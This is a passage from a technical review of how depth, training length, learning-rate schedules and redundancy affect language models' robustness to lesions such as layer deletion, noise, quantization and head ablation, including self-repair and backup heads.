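The proposed cause is that most current models normalize each block's input but not the residual stream itself. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) notes that the stream's mean and variance then grow across layers. Suppose the stream starts at length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After ℓ layers the stream has length √(ℓ + 1), so the 12th layer's output is 29% as long as the stream it joins, and the 48th layer's is 14%. With enough layers, the last ones barely change the stream's direction,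 a problem researchers call the curse of depth.

Lad and colleagues measured the feed-forward outputs of 16 real models and found that their length grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. This growth offsets some of the decline in late layers' relative contribution, so researchers need to measure that contribution to know it.

A model's design can affect how well it uses its depth. *IMU-1* (2026) describes multiplying the normalized input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to rebalance the layers' contributions. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 512 layers. The standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the design with 1/√ℓ scaling got worse beyond 96. The paper's own design, which varies the scale and angle of activations with depth, kept improving over almost the whole range, although the results at 512 layers come from a single run per design.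 Two models with 48 layers could therefore differ greatly in how much each layer contributes.

This adds another explanation for robustness to layer deletion, besides redundancy. A late layer in a deep model may do little in the first place, so deleting it would cause little harm even if nothing else could replace it.

### Noise added at every layer

Some lesions disturb every layer at once, so a deeper model receives more separate perturbations. Suppose an experimenter adds independent noise to the residual stream after each layer, with a standard deviation of ρr, where r is the RMS of the stream. If r is the same at every layer and later layers do not react to the noise, the final stream is the intact one plus the sum of L noise vectors. The variances of independent terms add, so the total has a standard deviation of:

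√(L × (ρr)²) = ρr√L

If the noise is independent across layers, the total relative noise after L layers is ρ√L. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.17 after 12 layers and 0.35 after 48, so the experimenter has to halve ρ in the deeper model to give both models the same total. Adding the same noise vector at every layer would instead give a total of ρL, and the deeper model would receive four times as much noise rather than twice as much.

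In practice the stream usually grows, and noise added early then makes up a smaller share of the final stream. With r_ℓ for the RMS after layer ℓ, the total becomes:

total relative noise = ρ √( (r₁/r_L)² + (r₂/r_L)² + … + 1 )

The table applies this formula to three patterns of growth. Its last row instead sets the noise to ρ times the size of each layer's own output.

| Noise at each layer | Total after 12 layers | Total after 48 layers | Ratio |
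|---|---|---|---|
| ρ times the stream, constant RMS | 3.5ρ | 6.9ρ | 2.0 |
| ρ times the stream, RMS growing as √ℓ | 2.5ρ | 4.9ρ | 1.9 |
| ρ times the stream, RMS growing 5% per layer | 2.7ρ | 3.3ρ | 1.2 |
| ρ times the layer's output, outputs at right angles | ρ | ρ | 1.0 |

If the RMS grows by 5% per layer, the depth effect almost disappears, because noise from the early layers becomes negligible by the end. This growth rate is not extreme, since it amounts to a tenfold increase over 48 layers, and the RMS in OLMo-2 1B rose about eightfold over only 16.

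In the last row, the total dose does not depend on depth because the layer outputs and their noise accumulate in the same way. (This ignores the embedding, which adds signal without noise.) Fornasiere and colleagues roughly followed this rule by applying dropout to each block's output, so their deeper models did not necessarily receive a larger total dose. A fixed σ at every layer also makes the total dose independent of depth if the RMS of the stream grows as √ℓ.

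These figures all assume that later layers pass the noise on unchanged. If each layer instead reduced the noise already in the stream by 10%, with the RMS constant, the total would be 2.2ρ after 12 layers and 2.3ρ after 48. If each layer amplified it by 5%, the totals would be 4.7ρ and 32ρ, a ratio of about 7. A small but consistent damping or amplification in each layer can therefore outweigh the factor √L. Activation plateaus and self-repair suggest that trained models suppress some small perturbations, but they could amplify noise large enough to push the stream off a plateau.

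An experimenter can measure this reaction by adding noise at one layer and recording its size relative to the stream at the last layer. But that size is part of the model's response to the dose. If the experimenter matched the noise at the last layer, a model that suppressed noise well would receive more of it, and the comparison would no longer show that ability. It is better to calculate the dose from the intact model's activation sizes and report the suppression separately.

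### Matching layers by relative position

To lesion one layer in each of two models, an experimenter must decide which layers correspond. The usual rule matches relative depth, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 24 of 48. Lad and colleagues found some support for this in several model families. Probes for the meaning of a word in context were most accurate near the middle layers, while units that promote particular next tokens began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at roughly 85% of the depth. But they call the boundaries between these stages of processing approximate and note that several stages can share a layer.

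Relative depth matches layers poorly near the ends of a network. A position 5% of the way through falls in the first layer of a 12-layer model and the third layer of a 48-layer one. Deleting the first layer is catastrophic, while the third is probably much less important. Massive activations also first appear at different relative depths, 6% in LLaMA2-7B and 10% in LLaMA2-13B. Deleting the layer at 8% would remove their source in one model but not in the other.

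The rule can fail throughout the network if the models' designs differ. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models that differed only in where they applied normalization. In the first, which normalized the residual stream after adding each block's output, removing layers from the first two-thirds of the network did little harm, but the last three layers were critical. In the second, which normalized each block's input, removing most layers after the first did almost no harm. The first model would therefore look fragile and the second robust after a lesion at 90% of the depth, but not after one at 20%. Even among models with the more common second design, Gromov and colleagues found unusual groups of similar early layers in the Qwen family, which may explain why those models tolerated less pruning.

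Deleting each layer in turn and comparing whole curves avoids having to choose one pair of layers, but averaging each curve makes the result depend on layer count. Suppose that in both a 12-layer and a 48-layer model, deleting the first layer raises the loss by 6 and deleting any other layer raises it by 0.1. The average increase is 0.59 for the 12-layer model and 0.22 for the 48-layer model, so the smaller model appears 2.7 times as fragile even though the deletions have the same effects in both. Reporting the first layer separately removes the difference.

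## Training length: how tokens per parameter change robustness

Developers often train every model in a family on the same text, so the larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 15,900 tokens per non-embedding parameter for Pythia 70M and 47 for Pythia 6.9B. If more tokens per parameter make a model more fragile, the small Pythia models will look more fragile than the large ones even if size itself has no effect.

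The number of training tokens per parameter roughly measures how heavily a model has been trained. The usual reference point is about 20, a 2022 estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Many newer models far exceed it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, put Llama-3-8B at about 2,000. Such a high ratio may help explain why the closely related Llama-3.1-8B tolerated pruning so much worse than the OPT models.

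### Quantization as a dose

Much of the evidence on training length comes from quantizing a model's weights. As in the simplest 8-bit method, the largest value sets the size of the steps. With M for the largest absolute weight in a group and b for the number of bits:

step = M / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Rounding to the nearest step causes an error with a standard deviation of about step/√12. If M is three times the RMS of the weights, the error is 12% of the RMS at 4 bits and 29% at 3 bits. If M is six times the RMS, the error is 25% of the RMS at 4 bits. Two models rounded to 4 bits can therefore receive different relative noise at the same nominal dose.

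Most of the studies below use GPTQ, which chooses the rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. Like SparseGPT, it limits the damage, so the lesion is milder than you would expect from the bit width.

### A size effect that reverses

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied over 1,500 quantized models. For their main analysis, they took 20 training checkpoints from each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and used GPTQ to round them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They stopped at 206 billion tokens because the training data repeats after that point. They then measured the rise in loss on 1,000 web texts and fitted this law:

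rise in loss = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of non-embedding parameters and P the number of bits. The table applies the law to two model sizes at 3 bits.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.096 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2 | 0.057 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 0.32 |
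| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 0.19 |

When both models train on the same number of tokens, the larger one loses less than the smaller one, by a factor of 1.7 (10^0.2261). When both train on 20 tokens per parameter, the larger one loses 2.0 times as much, because it trains on ten times as many tokens and 10^(0.5251 − 0.2261) is 2.0. The two would lose equally if the larger one trained on 2.7 times as many tokens as the smaller one. An experimenter can therefore make either model look more robust to the same lesion by changing how long each is trained.

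These factors are calculated from a law fitted to models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, up to 206 billion training tokens, and 2 to 4 bits. Ouyang and colleagues also use the law to predict the fragility of models trained on 100 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times more than it covers. The exponents also depend on which models the fit includes. The token counts that Ouyang and colleagues predict for 4-bit models imply exponents of about 0.66 for tokens (D) and 0.38 for parameters (N). With those exponents, a model ten times larger loses 2.4 times less at equal tokens and 1.9 times more at equal tokens per parameter.

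Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained separately for each token budget from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The fitted exponents were 0.51 for tokens (D) and 0.34 for parameters (N), so a model ten times larger degrades 2.2 times less at equal tokens but 1.5 times more at equal tokens per parameter. The trend also appeared with plain rounding, so it does not depend on GPTQ's method of limiting the damage.

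There is stronger evidence that larger models are more robust at equal tokens than that this advantage reverses at equal tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues consider their two exponents similar enough to treat the harm as depending roughly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. If the exponents were exactly equal, matching D/N would remove the size effect rather than reverse it.

### Gaussian noise in the weights

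Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested the effect of training length with Gaussian noise. They trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million non-embedding parameters on six token budgets from 4 to 128 billion. For the 30M model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. They then added noise to every weight:

noisy weight = trained weight + γsz

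Here z is a standard normal number, s is the standard deviation of that layer's weights before training, and γ sets the dose. At any fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity on C4 more in models that had trained on more tokens. Perplexity without noise fell over the same range, so the noise must also have raised loss more in those models. Under strong noise, longer training at first improved perplexity and then made it worse.

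This dose is absolute, because s stays the same however much training changes the weights. If the weights shrink during training, the noise grows relative to them, and a longer-trained model looks more fragile for that reason alone. A similar problem with activation scale produced the false decline in robustness in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment. Quantization is less vulnerable because its step size scales with the current weights, and it showed the same trend in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

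Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength a lowers the intact network's loss by a², but it also gives the noise something new to damage. With d for the width and γ for the standard deviation of the noise, the noisy network's loss changes by:

change in noisy loss = 2dγ²a − a²

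If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the noisy loss by 0.20, while learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training improves the intact network but harms the noisy one. Real language models are not linear, but the example shows that fragility can grow even if the network loses no spare components.

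The same study contains an example of the confound in larger models. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, OLMo-1B scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is not a lesion, but it also changes the weights. The difference between the two models does not show that larger models tolerate such changes better, because the 1B model's decline appeared beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the 7B model had reached only about 430.

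### Tokens or learning rate?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards zero by the end of training, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens trained on. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that earlier studies mistook the effect of this decay for an effect of training length.

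Their main example is SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The harm from 4-bit quantization grew early in training, stayed roughly level until the learning rate fell, and then rose sharply. The level stretch, which lasted until about 3,300 tokens per parameter, is hard to reconcile with a law in which harm grows as the square root of D.

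In a controlled test, researchers trained a 160M model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization harmed the resulting models by similar amounts. They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with two learning-rate schedules. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the harm from quantization grew with the number of tokens. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, it grew more slowly at 70M and not at all at 160M.

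A simple case shows how the learning rate could have this effect. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½κx², where x is a weight's distance from the minimum and κ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to:

new x = (1 − ηκ)x

If the curvature κ at a minimum is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the weight moves farther from the minimum at every step and cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved minima, and lowering it tenfold allows ten times the curvature. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the loss by ½κσ² on average, so the largest average increase the same noise can cause also grows tenfold.

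Language models use more complicated optimizers, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a matching pattern in their 160M model. The total curvature over all directions stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during decay. They also found that quantization changed models trained at lower learning rates less, so the lesion was smaller, yet the loss of these models rose more. Curvature doesn't fully explain the damage, though, because Springer and colleagues found that large perturbations did much more harm than curvature predicted.

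### Testing the objection

The objection applies most strongly to Ouyang and colleagues, who took their checkpoints from the middle of training runs. They suggest that early checkpoints tolerate rounding because their weights are still changing a lot from one checkpoint to the next, while late weights barely change. The learning rate helps determine how much weights change, so their explanation for the trend is also partly about learning rate.

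The two studies that trained separate models are harder to dismiss. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. Kumar and colleagues found the same trend in a 30M model when they replaced the cosine schedule with a linear decay. But with either schedule, a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments cannot fully separate the effect of training length from the effect of those extra steps. The slow growth that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found at 70M, despite the short decay, is better evidence that training length itself has some effect.

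Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found evidence for both causes. They trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters and measured how much fine-tuning raised their loss on the kind of text used in pretraining. With standard training, 60M models became more sensitive to fine-tuning as the budget grew to 192 billion tokens. At that budget, shortening the learning-rate decay made them less sensitive. The shortest decay tested, 5% of training, reduced sensitivity the most, although a decay of 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning.

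They also used sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards flatter regions by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. Sharpness-aware training reduced the harm from 4-bit quantization by 40% compared with the standard method. Both versions had the same size and the same number of training tokens, so size and token count alone don't determine a model's robustness.

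Lower intact loss alone does not seem to explain fragility, although decay lowers the loss too. Watts and colleagues found that models with the same intact loss differed in sensitivity depending on the training method. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, at similar loss, models trained at a higher learning rate tolerated quantization better.

The reversal in the Pythia law requires the exponent of D to be larger than that of N, so it becomes doubtful if learning-rate decay accounts for part of the apparent effect of tokens. If half of the D exponent came from decay, a model ten times larger would lose only 1.1 times more at equal tokens per parameter. If training length had no effect of its own, the larger model would lose 1.7 times less under either matching rule. The objection applies less to the N exponent, which comes from comparing different sizes at the same training step, though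 their peak learning rates may differ.

### Choosing checkpoints

Published checkpoints make it easy to match tokens per parameter, but the matched checkpoints can differ in learning rate. To give both models 20 tokens per parameter, an experimenter could take Pythia 1B after 20 billion tokens and Pythia 6.9B after 138 billion, which are about steps 9,500 and 65,700 of 143,000. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the smaller model's learning rate would be 99% of its peak and the larger model's would be 61%. If learning-rate decay makes models fragile, this comparison favours the smaller model.

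It is better to compare models that have each completed a learning-rate schedule of the same shape. Watts and colleagues did this with 20M, 60M and 150M models, training each on about 800 tokens per parameter (roughly 16, 48 and 120 billion tokens). They used these runs to compare training methods, but the same design would suit a comparison of sizes. An option that takes less compute is to train each model once at a constant learning rate, save checkpoints, and run a short decay from the checkpoint with the desired number of tokens.

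Experimenters also need to know whether a released model is an average of several checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of a 160M-parameter run. The averaged models had a higher loss than models that had gone through learning-rate decay before quantization, but a lower loss after both were quantized to 3 bits. The final 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo-2 models are averages of several training runs, while the 1B model comes from a single run. Averaging reduced the harm from 3-bit quantization in the larger models, so comparing the released models favours the larger models for a reason unrelated to size.

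### Perturbations followed by more training

A high learning rate can also make a model more sensitive if training continues after the perturbation. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights of a 77M model by a nominal 0.00001 partway through training, then trained the perturbed and original copies on identical data. When they perturbed the weights at step 2,000, the copies disagreed on 35.7% of their top predictions after 200 more steps, although their losses were nearly the same. After 1,000 more steps, disagreement was about 27% for copies separated at step 2,000 and at most 1.5% for those separated at step 4,000.

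Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with how far the two copies' updates eventually diverged. All ten came from one training run, so other changes during training could contribute to the correlation. The effect was much smaller in a 1B OLMo model, where the copies disagreed on about 2.3% of top predictions.

This is compatible with the quantization results because the two experiments measure different things. Quantization damages a fixed set of weights, and the harm depends on the loss around those weights. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the initial perturbation is tiny, but every later update can enlarge the difference between the copies, and a high learning rate makes those updates larger. The copies become different models of about equal quality.

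Studies that retrain a model after a lesion combine both effects. Even if the experimenter trains an intact copy on the same data, disagreement between the two models is weak evidence of lasting damage, because a negligible perturbation can also cause it. A persistent gap in loss between them is better evidence.

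## Redundancy: backup components and duplicated units

Researchers often attribute the robustness of large models to spare components that take over when others fail. Deleting one layer or pruning half the weights can't test this, because a component may be harmless to lose either because another one replaces it or because it did little in the first place. A better test is to lesion two components, A and B, separately and then together:

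interaction = harm(A and B) − harm(A) − harm(B)

If either component can do the other's job, losing one costs little, and losing both costs much more than the sum of the separate losses. The table gives invented values for four arrangements. Harm here is the fall in the model's margin, the gap between the logits of the right answer and the main wrong one. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities.)

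| Relation between A and B | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do separate jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B only processes A's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B cancels 70% of A's output | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, A adds 1 to the margin and B responds by subtracting 0.7. The interaction is positive even though neither component can replace the other. We can conclude that B is a backup for A only if the joint lesion also does much more harm than the worse single lesion. Here it does no more harm than lesioning A alone.

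*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured interactions between lesions in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with a later year than the one mentioned. Lesioning one early feed-forward block lowered the margin by 0.374, lesioning another lowered it by 0.517, and lesioning both lowered it by 1.107. The joint harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms by 0.216. This interaction is about a fifth of the joint harm, so the two blocks overlap only partly. Four of the six pairs among the first four blocks had a negative interaction, as you would expect if one block processes another's output.

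The word "redundancy" does not always mean a positive interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biology model, uses it for joint lesions whose effect is smaller than the sum of the single-lesion effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports the absolute size of the interaction divided by the sum of the single effects, which discards the sign.

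The choice of response measure can also create an interaction. Suppose a model has a margin of 3, and components A and B each contribute 2 to it. Losing one leaves a margin of 1 and losing both leaves −1, so the interaction measured on the margin is zero. But the model answers incorrectly only after the joint lesion, so on accuracy A and B look like perfect backups. With two possible answers, the loss rises by 0.26 after each single lesion and by 1.26 after the joint one. The joint rise is more than the sum of the single rises, so the interaction measured on the loss is also positive. The margin is therefore the safer measure, particularly when a larger model starts with a larger margin.

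Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three heads is enough to perform a function, lesioning any two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. A pairwise test would then detect less redundancy in a model with three interchangeable heads than in a model with two. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) likewise found, in experiments on images, that measurements on pairs of heads did not fully capture the effect of removing many at once.

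### Self-repair

Lesioning one component can also cause later ones to change their output in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair. They measure it by comparing the lesioned component's direct and total effects on the logit of a chosen token. The final residual stream is a sum, so if the final normalization factor is held fixed, each component adds its own amount to the logit, called its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logit when the component is lesioned and all later components can change their output in response.

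Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. The experimenter replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which brings its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

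McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person played. They lesioned one attention or feed-forward layer at a time at the last token, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although you would expect it to be at least as large because a lesion can also disrupt later layers.

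*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* found two ways a language model compensates for a lesioned attention layer. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the logit, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair varied with depth, and early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect to repair. Dropout during training had been suggested as a cause of self-repair, but this model was trained without it.

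Rushing and Nanda lesioned single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was greatest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount differed greatly between heads, even within a layer.

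Self-repair also differed between tokens for the same head. On some tokens later components repaired almost nothing, and on others they overcorrected, so that the lesion improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect barely predicted how far the logit fell. The neurons responsible for the repair varied too. When Rushing and Nanda lesioned one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A model's average self-repair therefore depends heavily on which heads and tokens the experimenter chooses.

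### Repair by the normalization factor

Some self-repair involves no change in any component's output. If a lesion shortens the final residual stream, normalization divides by a smaller factor and enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for a lesion with no later components to react to it, where S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

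Suppose the logit is 10 (relative to the average over all tokens), the head's direct effect is 0.5, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. This fall is 38% smaller than the head's direct effect, and rescaling what remains after the head is zeroed accounts for all of that apparent repair.

For a zeroed head whose output is short compared with the stream, the repaired share of its direct effect is roughly:

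share = q × c_stream / c_head

Here q is the cosine of the angle between the head's output and the stream, and c_stream and c_head are the cosines of the angles that the stream and the head's output make with the token's readout direction. In the example, q is 0.4 and c_stream equals c_head, so the formula gives a share of 40%. The share depends only on the geometry of the intact activations. A larger model whose heads' outputs are more closely aligned with its residual stream will therefore show more of this repair, even if it has no more backups.

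Replacing the output of one Pythia-160M head with output from other text lowered the normalization factor at 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the mean lowered the factor at 99% of them, and zeroing it lowered the factor at all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because some were extreme, and they call the result directional rather than precise. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

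An experimenter can remove this kind of repair by holding the normalization factors at their values from the intact model during the lesion. This should be routine when comparing model sizes, because a difference in activation statistics can otherwise be mistaken for redundancy.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best evidence for backups comes from a task in which GPT-2 small must choose between two names, as in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name-mover" heads help produce the right name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) lesioned all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Lesioning the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as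 the sum of their individual effects.

To check that the backups' reaction mattered, Gong and colleagues held the backups at their intact outputs while lesioning the name-movers. The margin fell by a further 0.57. With the normalization factors held fixed, the backups' importance still grew by about 80% as much, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

One method for finding backups ranks every head by how much more harm its lesion does once the name-movers are gone. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing sets of three other heads, chosen to damage the model about as much as losing the name-movers did, did not reveal the backups. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

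Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. These measurements include the component's activation, its gradient and the effect of lesioning it alone. A model full of backups and a model full of useless heads could therefore look equally robust to single lesions.

### Backups or counterweights?

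Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that components switch on when others fail. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much other components contributed:

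contribution = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 when the neuron has its intact value, 0 when it is halfway between its values on the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite version. Each component has a constant slope γ, and "own" is its contribution at λ = 0. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the neuron's signal weakens. Of 81 components that the neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

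A straight line suggests that the component was already reacting to the neuron before the lesion, but the component may still act as a backup in practice. With γ = −1.5 and own = 1, a component lowers the margin by 0.5 in the intact model but raises it by 1 when the neuron's signal is gone, so it makes up for part of the loss whether or not the lesion activated it. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task followed the law, all of them as counterweights. That explains how these heads respond, but the large joint effect that Gong and colleagues measured remains.

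The experiment also shows that ordinary lesions do not give a consistent dose. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. For the true statement, zeroing the neuron corresponds to λ = −3, which is three times as far past the midpoint as the false version's value. For the false statement, zeroing corresponds to λ = 3, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Two models with different average activations can therefore show different amounts of self-repair because zeroing gave them different doses.

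In these models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the measured response, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated. Much of the gap may come from the difference in lesions, since removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while changing a neuron to its value on the opposite statement does not necessarily do so.

### Duplicated units in wide image networks

The most direct experiments on width and redundancy used image classifiers, not language models. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) removed random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer without retraining. They tested a fully connected network on handwritten digits and Wide-ResNet-28 networks on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

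| Data | Width of last hidden layer | Neurons needed to keep training accuracy near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR100 | 1,024 | about 200 |

The CIFAR10 network could therefore lose about 80% of these neurons and still classify nearly all of its training images correctly. A random group above the critical size could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly, with nearly independent errors. Doimo and colleagues call such a group a clone. Once a layer is wide enough, extra neurons form more clones instead of representing new features, so the number of clones grows in proportion to width.

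This is real redundancy, since each clone can perform the whole layer's function. But test error was still higher with fewer neurons, because a wide layer also averages out the clones' independent errors. Above the critical size, a group of neurons from the wide network did about as well on test images as a complete network as wide as the group.

Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on their training data. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, still misclassified about 8% of its training images and showed no signs of clones, even with 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer. Language models don't come close to predicting ordinary text perfectly, so if the same condition applies to them, width alone should not produce clones. This is only an analogy, and a language model could still duplicate particular functions it has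 learned very well.

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguished robustness to lesions from duplication. They called a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. They trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on artificial data. They trained most of these networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard.

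Doubling a network's width usually more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The balance between the two depended on the size of the initial random weights. With small initial weights, wider AlexNets tolerated random removal of units much better than narrow ones. With larger initial weights, they gained far less tolerance but developed many more correlated units. Accuracy did not fall as width increased in either case, so neither greater width nor more duplication guarantees greater robustness to lesions.

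Removing a duplicate unit can still disrupt the network. Suppose two units always have the same activity of 1, and the next layer multiplies one by 10.5 and the other by −9.5. Together they contribute 1, but removing the first leaves −9.5 and removing the second leaves 10.5. By contrast, removing a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero has no effect, even if no other unit resembles it. Finding similar units in a large model is therefore not evidence that they can replace each other.

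### Do larger language models have more backups?

Most studies that link size to redundancy in language models infer the redundancy from robustness. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers and suggested that the models act like ensembles of shallower networks. Frantar and Alistarh pruned weights and suggested that some were spare. Neither study compared the effect of lesioning several components together with the sum of the effects of lesioning each one alone.

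The self-repair studies do not settle the question either. McGrath and colleagues studied one model. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across model sizes but did not report whether it grew with size. Their single-head lesions also would not have shown whether the larger models had more backups. Ahmad and colleagues compared four models of similar size from different families, plus GPT-2 small.

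Studies of joint lesions in several models are more relevant. Gong and colleagues applied their method to eight models besides GPT-2 small, and in all eight the heads it selected completed the known circuit better than random heads did. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lesioned five heads that continue repeated text, then the other heads in the larger connected group, and then the whole group. It reports that the result holds in six models from three families. Both studies' findings extend beyond one model, but they don't show whether the interaction grows with model size when design and training are held equal.

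A larger model can be more robust to single lesions than a smaller one even if it has no backups. Suppose 10 heads in a small model each add 0.3 to a margin of 3, and 100 heads in a large model each add 0.03. Removing one head reduces the small model's margin by 10% and the large model's by 1%. Removing half the heads halves the margin in both models, because the heads' effects add with no interactions. If the large model had backups, its margin would fall slowly as the first heads were removed, then steeply as the backups ran out.

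The Pythia models would suit a direct test. For a task that all of them can do, an experimenter could find the main heads in each model, lesion them, and then also lesion the heads whose importance grew the most after the first lesion. Dividing the interaction by the joint harm would put the models on a common scale, where the interchangeable pair in the first table scores 0.9 and the independent pair scores zero. The larger models have far more heads, so a search for backups is more likely to find apparent ones by chance. To guard against this, the experimenter would have to choose the heads on one set of prompts, measure the interaction on another, and compare the result with random sets of heads.

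The result could also depend on the training checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) lesioned two heads in Pythia-14M that help the model resolve ambiguous words. At step 2,000, lesioning both did much more harm than lesioning either one. By the end of training, lesioning one of them did nearly as much harm as lesioning both, so the other head provided little backup at that point.

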